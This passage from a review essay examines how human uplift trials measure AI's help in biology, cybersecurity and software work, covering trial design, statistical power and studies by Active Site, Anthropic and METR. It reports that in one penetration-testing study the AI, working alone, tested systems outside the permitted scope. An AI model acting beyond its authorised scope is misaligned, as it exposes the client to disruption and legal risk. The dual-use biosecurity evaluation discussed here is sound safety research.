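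It is therefore better to prevent unauthorized AI use than to correct for it afterwards. Practitioners' remedies include lending participants restricted laptops, blocking AI sites on the network, recording what participants do, and offering an amnesty at the end in which they can admit to using AI without losing any money. Participants with restricted laptops can still use AI on their phones, but an amnesty may reveal some of the use that monitoring missed. Monitoring matters even in short trials, as the pilots of Shen and Tamkin's coding experiment showed.

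Real attackers would be highly motivated, so researchers offer bonuses for success to make participants try hard. These bonuses also give the control group a reason to cheat. Paskov and colleagues note that contamination may be less of a problem when participants have little to gain from doing well, but such a trial also shows less about determined people.

People in the control group can benefit from AI indirectly if someone in the other group passes on the AI's answers, which researchers call spillover. Researchers can reduce it by scheduling the groups at different times or recruiting them in different places. In a school or office where everyone talks, they can randomise whole classes or teams, but they then need more participants because people in the same class or team tend to resemble one another.

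### A model that changes during the trial

Unlike a drug, an AI model can change partway through a trial, because the company can update the model or its safeguards at any time, often without telling anyone. One practitioner planned a cybersecurity study around models that could run code and install software, but later found that the same model refused far more requests and that the earlier version was no longer available.

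If the AI model is updated during a trial, the effect on the results depends on who gets which version. Suppose the old version raises the success rate from 20 to 30 per cent and the new one raises it to 50. If half the AI group uses each, the group's overall success rate will be 40 per cent, which isn't the rate for either version. If everyone in the AI group gets the update at the same point in their work, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If only some people get the update, comparisons within the AI group also become unreliable, because a difference between novices and experienced users might come from the model version.

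Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through data collection for *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), and the researchers let participants use it to imitate real conditions. Eleven per cent did, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results, but with so few users they could have detected only a large effect.

The interviewees wanted developers to guarantee access to a fixed version of the model for the length of a study. Some security-sensitive work would also need a version without safeguards. But a fixed version may be out of date by the time the results appear, especially if the trial takes a year.

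### Today's users and practised users

A trial's results also depend on how well participants use AI. McCaslin and colleagues heard that people in the AI group often use the AI less than researchers expect. They may not realise, for example, that they can photograph a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. Others rely on it too much and forget that they can also search the web.

One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that researchers confuse how much AI helps people now with how much it would help after the model's release, once people have had a few years to get better at using AI. Suppose novices succeed 20 per cent of the time alone and 30 per cent with a model, but practised users of the same model would reach 50 per cent. A trial with novices would measure the current benefit correctly but badly understate the later one. A developer needs to know the later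 benefit before publishing a model's weights, because it can't withdraw them afterwards.

Researchers can move towards it by recruiting experienced users or training participants beforehand. They can also measure participants' experience in advance, balance it between the groups and report results for each level of experience. A lesson on using AI for biology may also teach some biology, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving both groups the same lesson to avoid counting that knowledge as uplift. But a morning's training can't replace years of practice, and nobody can teach techniques that users have yet to invent. A trial with trained users is therefore better read as a lower estimate of what practised users will achieve than as a forecast.

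### Participants and markers who know too much

Participants in an uplift trial know whether they have AI, because a chatbot has no equivalent of the placebo pill used in drug trials, and this can change how hard they try. Those without AI may feel cheated and give up, which exaggerates the measured uplift, or work harder to prove a point, which reduces it. Those with AI may do better partly because they expect to. Researchers can give both groups the same interface and switch off the AI features for one, but this only prevents the effect of a better interface from being mistaken for an effect of the AI.

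Participants' expectations of AI can be part of its real-world effect. Someone who attempts a hard task because they believe AI will get them through it would do the same outside the laboratory. Paskov and colleagues conclude that researchers have to decide whether they are measuring the model alone or the model as people use it, including the effect of users' confidence in it.

Graders don't need to know which participants had AI. In the trial by Gupta and colleagues, participants wrote plans, and staff removed remarks such as "the LLM told me" before experts saw them. Two technical and two operational experts scored each plan, and a further expert joined when two scores were too far apart. Experts may still recognise an AI's style. They may also give fluent, well-organised text higher marks for completeness than its content deserves, which is another case of Messick's construct-irrelevant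 variance. Nobody could ethically carry out the plans, so the scores are judgements of what would have happened.

### How many people a trial needs

A trial needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 40 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If a quarter of the control group cheats, the measured rise is only from 25 to 40 per cent, and the trial needs about 150 people in each group. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants. A trial of that size with two equal groups would detect the full rise a little under two-thirds of the time and the smaller one about 40 per cent of the time.

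Testing whether AI helps novices more than experts requires about four times the sample needed to measure AI's average effect, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. A trial of ordinary size can therefore report an average but miss a small subgroup that gained a great deal, and in security work that subgroup may be the whole concern.

### Three proposed standards

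One of the interviewed practitioners said that developers' published reports often don't reveal whether participants had a day or a week, or whether the task was a multiple-choice exam or a planning exercise. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, addresses such omissions with 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. For instance, developers should state which scores would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and whether they chose those scores before seeing the results. They can give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then publicly vouches for them.

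A developer could comply fully with STREAM while describing a poor test, because STREAM covers only the quality of the report. Its criteria are for benchmarks, and it addresses uplift trials only in an appendix of preliminary advice. The appendix recommends reporting how researchers recruited and trained participants, which models and safeguards they used, and how they dealt with cheating.

The 33 guidelines, from May 2026, are for randomised trials and cover design and analysis as well as reporting. They include a template for properly limited claims, which specify the population, task, kind of AI access, effect size with its uncertainty, comparison and period. A claim such as "the model provides no meaningful uplift" leaves out these details. Nobody has yet shown that following the guidelines produces better studies.

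The guidelines' strictest rule requires a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims that AI has an effect. This guards against false alarms, which is sensible when a company is advertising a productivity gain. In a safety trial, the worse mistake is to miss a real effect, and a stricter threshold makes that more likely. The median-sized trial above would detect a rise from 20 to 40 per cent only about 30 per cent of the time. The guidelines also recommend planning for larger samples and treating p-values as a matter of degree, but a developer in a hurry could adopt only the threshold.

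The threshold-exceedance framework of July 2026, by Gupta and colleagues, is a procedure for deciding whether a model provides "material" uplift in planning an attack. One group plans without the model, a second plans with it, and a third plans without it on the first day and revises the plan with it on the second. This design separates help in creating a plan from help in improving one. Uplift on a given measure is material if, in both comparisons, the increase is statistically significant and at least 10 per cent of the measure's range. In their trial of 527 people, only the radiological domain met this rule.

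Nobody got a second day to improve a plan without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from the extra hours. A fourth group that revised its plans unaided would have shown how much of it did.

### Testing against zero and testing against a limit

A significance test normally checks whether the data are compatible with no effect, but a regulator usually wants to know whether the effect is above some limit, and the answers can differ. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, explains that a result that isn't significant doesn't show that two things are equivalent, because the study may have been too small. To show that a difference is negligible, researchers set a limit in advance and check that the whole confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, lies within it.

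The table gives four invented results on a 100-point scale with a limit of 10 points. The last column applies Gupta and colleagues' size and significance rule to a single comparison.

| Measured gain (95% interval) | Differs from zero? | Above the 10-point limit? | Material under the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (12 to 28) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 12 (2 to 22) | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| 6 (−6 to 18) | No | Unclear | No |
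| 4 (1 to 7) | Yes | No | No |

The rule tests for significance against zero and then compares the measured gain with the limit, without allowing for the uncertainty in that gain. The second result therefore counts as material even though the true gain could be as low as 2 points, which is a reasonable precaution. The third result is more worrying, because it counts as immaterial even though the true gain could be 18 points. "Not material" can thus mean either that a trial showed the uplift to be small or that the trial was too small to tell, and readers need the interval to know which.

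Showing that a model's uplift is below a limit takes a large trial. If 20 per cent of people succeed with or without AI, researchers need about 250 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of showing that the uplift is under 10 percentage points. Few of the trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed were that big.

Other parts of the framework also make it harder to declare a danger. Gupta and colleagues correct for testing many measures, which lowers the risk of a false alarm but makes each test stricter. A model that helped people only to create plans, and not to improve them, would not count as providing uplift, even though the two effects went in opposite directions in at least one domain of their own trial. They declare uplift overall only when the model also meets all their additional criteria, including one that compares the plans' estimated chances of success with the record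 of real plots. The 10 per cent limit is also a difference, so it can miss a large relative gain when success is rare. If experts put the chance that a plan would succeed at 5 per cent without the model and 12 per cent with it, the gain would count as immaterial, although the chance had more than doubled.

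## What uplift trials have found in biology and cybersecurity

The first well-known uplift trials in biology appeared in early 2024. RAND, an American research institute, had 36 people, from novices to experts, plan biological attacks on paper, either with the internet alone or with a language model as well. Plans scored slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with another. OpenAI gave planning questions to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. None of these differences was statistically significant. Refusals hindered RAND's participants, who used public models, whereas OpenAI supplied a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards.

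Two studies published in 2026 tested the much stronger models of mid-2025, and their results seem to conflict. AI helped novices do far better at answering biology questions on a computer, but it did not make novices more likely to finish practical work in a laboratory.

### Novices answering questions on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices eight sets of difficult biology tasks. Everyone could search the internet, and participants working with AI could also use several leading models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Ten people without a science background answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47, who had a scientific or technical background and could program, did longer coding tasks,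 usually one each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

Zhang and colleagues found that AI helped novices substantially. After adjustment, novices answered correctly about 5 per cent of the time without AI and just over 17 per cent of the time with it, or roughly three and a half times as often. The paper reports this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), not the share of correct answers. Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight task sets. On the eighth, the researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper, which may have replaced much of the AI's help.

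Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 per cent without AI and 27.7 per cent with it, while experts scored 22.2 per cent. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and we don't know how far ahead they would have been with the same help.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did with AI. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2 per cent by itself, while novices with AI scored 25.3 per cent. The novices could have nearly doubled their score by copying that model's answers, if they had known which model to copy. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with AI scored 27.8 per cent and the best model alone scored 21.1 per cent. A few participants had found that exam's questions posted in full online, which may explain part of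 the novices' lead. The novices could also question several models and search the web, while each model alone had to answer from a single prompt.

The researchers told the control group not to use AI and to search with Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI-written answers. They could see all AI use on the study's own platform but not elsewhere. They argue that most people doing the written tasks had little reason to cheat because they were staff paid hourly to work in person, with no bonus for correct answers. This is plausible, but the lack of a bonus could also have exaggerated the uplift. With no reward for a correct answer, someone searching the web may soon give up on a hard virology question, while someone with AI can get an answer with little effort.

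### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the same generation of models on physical laboratory work. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial from June to August 2025 and randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and AI (77). Over 39 four-hour sessions, they worked alone on five tasks that together model the stages of building a virus, using low-risk materials. Nobody gave them protocols or taught them to use the equipment. The scientists who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI.

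The main outcome was success on all three core tasks. Four people with AI achieved this, compared with five people without it. Active Site gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification (extension) | 10% | 7% |
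| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in cell culture came closest to significance, and people with AI also completed that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the AI group's lead in cell culture was significant (79.7 against 62.5 per cent). But leaving out people who stopped coming can bias the comparison, because AI may have affected who stayed.

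The signs that AI helped were clearer in the intermediate steps than in the completed tasks. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group succeeded. The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which they chose after the trial. With this model, they estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped, but the interval includes effects ranging from a modest reduction in success to more than a doubling.

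This trial restricted the control group's access to AI more strictly than the computer study did. Researchers supplied the participants' laptops and phones, and firewalls blocked chatbots and the AI answers in search results. Participants could read online forums but not post questions, and they had no email or messaging. In an exit survey, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to occasionally using AI, and excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Others may have used AI without admitting it, but use would have had to be much more common than reported to hide a large effect.

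### What 77 people per group could detect

Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to succeed. They planned for 18.8 per cent of the control group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) expected 12 and 27 per cent.

The control group's actual success rate was 6.6 per cent. At that rate, a trial with 77 people per group has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if AI more than triples the success rate, to about 22 per cent (about 17 successes against five). This assumes the usual two-sided test; the one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used lowers the required rate to about 20 per cent. Detecting a doubling would take about 320 people per group.

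The result for the core tasks is therefore compatible with AI either greatly lowering or greatly raising novices' success rate. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6 per cent of novices succeed without AI, about 2 to 17 per cent might succeed with it.

Because so few participants completed all three core tasks, the result may also have depended heavily on how many unusually able people each group happened to get. Participants had to pass cell culture before attempting virus production. If success at cloning and at virus production were otherwise unrelated, about 3 per cent of the AI group and 2 per cent of the control group would have completed all three tasks. The actual rate was about twice that in the AI group and three times that in the control group, probably because the same people tended to succeed at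 both cloning and virus production.

This problem is even worse in very small trials. The Los Alamos pilot described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* gave ten novices a simpler laboratory task. Three of the five with AI completed it on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, a split at least this favourable to AI would still occur about one time in four. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, and the paper's totals for the control group after a second attempt don't add up. Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the pilot, conclude that uplift studies shouldn't pursue statistical power at all, but studies without it can't show whether AI changes how many people finish.

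### Why the results differ

AI seems to have helped less with finishing the laboratory work than with the computer tasks, and low statistical power can't explain the whole difference. If AI had multiplied the odds of completing the core laboratory tasks by 4.16, as it did for correct answers in the computer study, the success rate would have risen from 6.6 to about 23 per cent. The AI group would then have had about 17 or 18 successes instead of four, and the trial would probably have detected the effect.

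The usual explanation, that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that is hard to learn from text, fits some of the results better than others. It is consistent with participants in both groups naming YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. But AI seemed to help most with cell culture, which people had expected to be hard for novices because it relies on careful handling and a trained eye. AI made no visible difference to final success in molecular cloning, which included a good deal of work on paper. Participants had to choose the right DNA fragments and reagents, and the models frequently got these wrong. People with AI requested their first materials sooner than the control group but were no more likely to request the right ones.

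A test question also gives the novice a stated problem and the information needed to solve it. In a laboratory, novices have to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it, often without knowing which details matter. Participants in Bean and colleagues' medical trial had the same difficulty when they left symptoms out of their messages. Laboratory mistakes also accumulate over days, whereas a wrong answer to one test question doesn't affect the next.

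The participants' skill with AI may also have mattered. Some participants in the computer study had experience in testing language models or writing prompts. Everyone in the laboratory trial had four hours of general training in using AI, but 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped the AI identify what had gone wrong. Participants who used the AI more or uploaded more images were not clearly more successful at cell culture, but people with better technique might still have done better.

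*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that discusses both studies, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Neither study was designed to test this. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that prior biology experience changed how much AI helped with cell culture, but nearly all their participants had very little.

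### People with doctorates

Most published trials with experts come from Anthropic, and all those described here test planning and written work. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus that other scientists had already made. Six used only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Graders scored each protocol for quality and checked it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

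Protocols written with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures and were significantly better than the control group's. *Section 2*, an online summary of this part of the system card, gives the control group's average score as 0.27 out of 1. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and even the best had two critical failures. Anyone who followed one exactly would have failed, though an expert might have noticed and corrected the mistakes.

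The same trial gives little evidence that the biologists improved on the AI's work. In five runs where the AI worked alone with extra tools, its protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures. All five scored at least as well as the median biologist using the same model. The extra tools make the comparison imperfect, but the result resembles that of the computer study, where novices often did worse than the model alone.

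Comparisons between models are less reliable, because each group was small and the conditions changed. Biologists with the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures in an earlier trial, while those with its successor, Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The newer model is probably not less helpful. The Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three to use their 16 hours, and may have included better biologists.

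Some of Anthropic's other "uplift trials" had no control group. In one, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan catastrophic scenarios, and graders judged how much the model had helped. No plan was both likely to succeed and greatly helped by the model. This result is some evidence about the plans, but the graders had to guess what the same biologists would have written without AI.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported a chemistry trial of Mythos 5 with a control group. Seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three used only the internet. Anthropic says the model provided significant uplift, but with only three people in the control group, one unusually weak chemist could have made a large difference to the result. The chemists' plans were plausible on paper but had physical and scaling problems that the model couldn't solve.

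A separate exercise with Mythos 5 tested whether AI could replace specialist knowledge. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from an invented disease. Three were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams. Anthropic says this suggests that the model "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge". But if all six teams had been equally good, generalists would still have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. Every team used AI, so the exercise also couldn't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

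When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists came out slightly ahead. Graders still couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the strongest generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Together, the two exercises suggest that generalists with AI can come close to specialists with AI on a design task, but they don't measure uplift for either group.

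Other developers have published much less. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and credited only Anthropic with a trial. That trial had groups of eight to ten people. Amazon has since reported the 527-person planning trial by Gupta and colleagues.

### Penetration testers with and without AI

Few controlled uplift studies in cybersecurity have been published. The most informative so far is *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), which studied penetration testers, people who attack an organisation's computer systems with its permission to find weaknesses. The researchers paired 40 participants, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair access to AI. Everyone had eight hours to test an identical copy of a practice network. The AI was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash running in Claude Code, a program that lets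 a model carry out tasks on a computer. The researchers chose this model partly because it rarely refused authorised security work.

Participants earned one to eight points for each security problem they demonstrated, depending on its severity. The network had an outer part that anyone could reach and an internal part that participants had to break into. The researchers also let the AI attempt the whole test by itself.

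| Result | People with AI | People without AI | AI alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Found a problem in the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Tested systems outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The person with AI had the higher score in 18 of the 20 pairs. The groups were much smaller than those in the laboratory trial, but the difference in access to the internal network is unlikely to be due to chance. If AI had no effect, a difference in access at least this favourable to the AI group would occur in about one in 650 trials. Even so, the highest individual score, 158, came from someone without AI, and the control group found 16 problems that nobody in the AI group found.

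Whether people added anything to the AI depends on the measure. The AI alone scored higher than the average person using it, but most people using AI got into the internal network and the AI alone did not. Yu and colleagues suggest that people and AI together can make progress that is difficult for either alone, which is plausible because participants often redirected the AI when it got stuck or reported a new target. But the researchers ran the AI alone only once. By the 95 per cent standard used earlier for copied answers, one failure rules out only a success rate of 95 per cent or higher. Twenty solo runs would have been a much fairer comparison with 20 people.

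To keep the control group from using AI, the researchers banned all language models and recorded the screens of the machines used for the attack. The recordings would show someone using a chatbot on those machines but not on a phone.

The AI group also made 505 attempts to test systems outside the permitted scope, compared with eight in the control group. Four people accounted for 87 per cent of the 505, but the problem was widespread even without them. Such attempts are a serious risk for a company that hires penetration testers, because an unauthorised test could disrupt its business or break the law. Criminals have no permitted scope, so for them the same behaviour might just mean testing more systems.

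Other public studies in this field can't measure uplift so directly. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) uses data from a hacking competition to compare different degrees of human involvement, but competitors chose their own methods, so the more skilled may have favoured particular ones. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) follows a novice learner and compares their results with those of people who attempted a national competition. It can show how AI helps someone get started, but not what that person would have achieved without it. Neither these studies nor the trial by Yu and colleagues shows how much AI would help complete beginners attack a real organisation.

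### Novices or experts

Researchers disagree about how much trials with novices reveal about the danger. Luca Righetti of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, helped to run the laboratory trial. In a February 2026 essay, he writes that the trial made several people lower their estimates of the current risk. He also warns that such trials may underestimate what AI can do in the real world, because users' skills and the tools built around a model both take time to develop. Hong and colleagues also say that their result shouldn't be treated as a worst-case estimate.

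However, the trial may overstate how many novices would succeed, with or without AI. Participants didn't have to equip a laboratory, obtain materials or combine their separate tasks into one project, all of which a real novice would have to do. The trial could still understate AI's contribution if AI is especially helpful with the parts that were left out.

Another objection is that novices are the wrong people to study. Experts are much closer to success, so a little help might be enough for them but not for a novice. Experts are also better at spotting bad advice. In the tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. In the 2024 OpenAI trial, the experts' gain in accuracy was more than three times the students', although neither gain was statistically significant.

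However, experts may have less to gain from AI because they already know much of the information it could provide. Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview concluded that it helped most where the user knew least. One cautioned that this might be an illusion, since people are worse at recognising errors outside their own field. Both views could be right about different parts of a task. AI can help people who know less by supplying missing facts, but its mistakes also do them more harm.

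The number of people in each group also matters. Suppose AI raised the chance of success from 0 to 0.1 per cent for each of 1,000 novices, and from 10 to 20 per cent for each of 20 experts. It would add one expected success among the novices and two among the experts. With 10,000 novices, it would add ten, making novices the greater concern. A trial can estimate the change in success rates, but not how many people would try.

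Righetti wants researchers to start piloting expert trials now. These trials will be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new. The penetration testing study shows that trials with skilled people are feasible in cybersecurity, where participants can attack a practice network and researchers can check whether they got in. In biology, a written plan is much easier to collect than a laboratory result, but the novice trials suggest that the two can lead to very different conclusions.

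### Trials every six months

The laboratory trial was also too slow to keep up with model releases. Righetti counts four new frontier models that came out while it was running. Developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for an eight-week experiment. Righetti therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from releases, and using them to check the faster benchmarks that developers run on every model.

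Righetti sees the shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than cost. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. It cost $1.9 million, compared with his estimates of $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. He says adding another AI model is easy once a trial has recruited its participants. But measuring each model's effect separately would mean dividing the participants between models, and 77 people were already too few to detect anything less than a very large effect on the core tasks.

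Even twice-yearly trials would lag behind new models. Active Site's participants started work in late June 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, nearly eight months later. If new trials started every six months and took as long to publish, the latest published result would always be for models from about 8 to 14 months earlier. Faster analysis would help, as would Righetti's idea of a continuous trial that recruits people as new models appear.

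Using trials to calibrate benchmarks could fill some of the gap, but only if benchmark scores have a stable relationship with what people achieve in a laboratory. One trial can't establish this. Models had already outscored experts on biology benchmarks when forecasters predicted that AI would more than double the success rate in Active Site's trial. The result was well below their prediction. Repeated trials would show whether higher benchmark scores eventually lead to more success in the laboratory. They would also help reveal changes in the novices, who are likely to become more practised with AI.

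A future trial could considerably change opinions about the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial would be associated with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

Righetti's proposal covers only releases that developers can at least partly reverse, which excludes models with published weights. A company that controls access to its model can strengthen the safeguards if a trial finds more uplift than expected, so he thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely.

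## Trials with programmers, and the loss of the no-AI group

Researchers in biology and cybersecurity could still find people willing to work without AI, but programmers willing to do so are becoming scarce, as METR (2026) found when it tried to update an earlier experiment.

### Sixteen developers, with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first experiment, which ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They listed the tasks in advance and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and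 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

Listing the tasks before randomising them kept the work the same under either condition. In trials that count lines of code, wordier code can look like more work. Randomising tasks instead of people also made METR's small trial of 16 developers fairly precise, because every developer worked under both conditions. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three company experiments that randomised access to an AI coding assistant among 4,867 developers. It estimated that the assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 6 to 46 per cent. METR's interval was about as wide.

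Tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI (interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. AI may have been less useful to them than it would be to most programmers, because they knew their projects unusually well and those projects had strict quality standards. Becker and colleagues cautioned that later models might well speed up even these developers.

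### Fifty-seven developers, and a result METR doesn't trust

In August 2025, METR started a second experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new developers took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR judged these results unreliable and thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by more than these estimates.

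Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 10 per cent of the time on six of them and 80 per cent on the other four. All ten would take 62 hours with AI instead of 100, a saving of 38 per cent. If the developer withholds the four tasks that AI helps with most, the experiment covers only the other six, which take 54 hours instead of 60. The measured saving is then 10 per cent. Fair coin flips don't correct this error, and recruiting more developers who behave the same way would only make the wrong estimate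 more precise.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This is a different problem, because it makes the two sets of tasks differ after the coin flip. Suppose developers predict that every task will take three hours, but without AI half take one hour and half take five. AI saves 20 per cent on all of them, so tasks with AI average 2.4 hours. If developers abandon half of the long tasks they have to do without AI, the no-AI tasks they finish average 2.33 hours, and AI appears to slow people down. Adjusting for predicted difficulty can't correct this, because the prediction was the same for every task.

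### How much the missing tasks might matter

Withheld tasks make AI look less useful only if developers can tell which tasks it would speed up. They predicted this poorly in the first experiment, so it's unclear whether they can. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tested this by reanalysing the second dataset. AI reduced the time taken by about 12 per cent on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and by 5 per cent on the rest. This suggests developers had some ability to tell which tasks AI would speed up, but TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference, and didn't estimate the uncertainty.

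TFD also roughly adjusted for the missing data. Over the whole dataset, AI saved 6 per cent. If half the tasks and developers were missing, and they resembled those with the largest savings in the data, the figure would be about 20 per cent. Half is probably too many, since METR's 30 to 50 per cent is the share of developers who withheld something, and each could have withheld only one task. But AI may also have saved far more on the missing tasks than on any that remained. Cutting a task from 20 hours to two saves 90 per cent, and there is no way to tell from the submitted tasks how many like that were withheld.

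Lower pay probably made the selection bias worse. METR paid $150 an hour in the first experiment and $50 in the second, so developers earned less for any extra time a task took without AI. METR concluded from interviews and surveys that developers' higher expectations of AI mattered more than the pay cut. Because the pay, the tools and the selection of tasks all changed between the experiments, the shift from 19 per cent slower to 18 per cent faster doesn't measure progress in AI alone.

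Timing the work had also become harder. A developer might spend ten minutes instructing an AI agent and checking its work, and do something else for the other 50 minutes the agent needs. AI looks six times as fast if the developer records ten minutes instead of an hour. Ten minutes is closer to how much of the developer's time the task took up, but only if the developer used the other 50 minutes well.

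### Other ways to run the experiment

METR listed several alternatives, including giving everyone the same fixed tasks so that nobody can withhold any. The researchers then have to choose the tasks, and their choice can largely determine the result.

In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) describes an engineer who writes documents and code changes and needs both. A document takes an hour with or without AI. A code change takes five hours without AI and one with it. Before AI, the engineer fills an eight-hour day with four documents and 0.8 of a code change. With AI, the best use of the day is four of each.

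| What the researchers compare | Calculation | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed for the old day's work | 8 hours against 4.8 | 67% |
| Value of what the engineer produces in a day | 4 against 1.79 | 124% |
| Time needed for the new day's work | 24 hours against 8 | 200% |

The value of a day's work here is the square root of documents times code changes. A trial using tasks from before AI would understate the gain in value. Using today's tasks would overstate it, because the trial would include three days of work that nobody would have done without AI.

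If the trial assigned developers instead of tasks, each developer would have AI for everything or for nothing, and could no longer save particular tasks for AI while doing the others for the experiment. But half the participants would have to give up AI completely, so more would refuse to join. The trial would also need far more people, since Cui and colleagues studied thousands of developers and still got a wide interval.

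Shorter experiments with higher pay would deal with refusal most directly. They will become more expensive as AI improves, because researchers have to pay for the extra time people need without it. At $150 an hour, a 20-hour task would cost $3,000. Short experiments also can't cover the long projects on which agents might help most. Still, a short, well-paid trial with fixed tasks looks like the best of these options for anyone who needs a fair comparison, as long as they report the result as the effect on those tasks.

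Surveys avoid the problem because nobody has to stop using AI. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median estimates of the value of their work were 1.4 to 2 times as high with AI, depending on the question. METR's staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong developers' estimates had been in the first experiment. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two of the questions about value. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

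### Measuring output from company records

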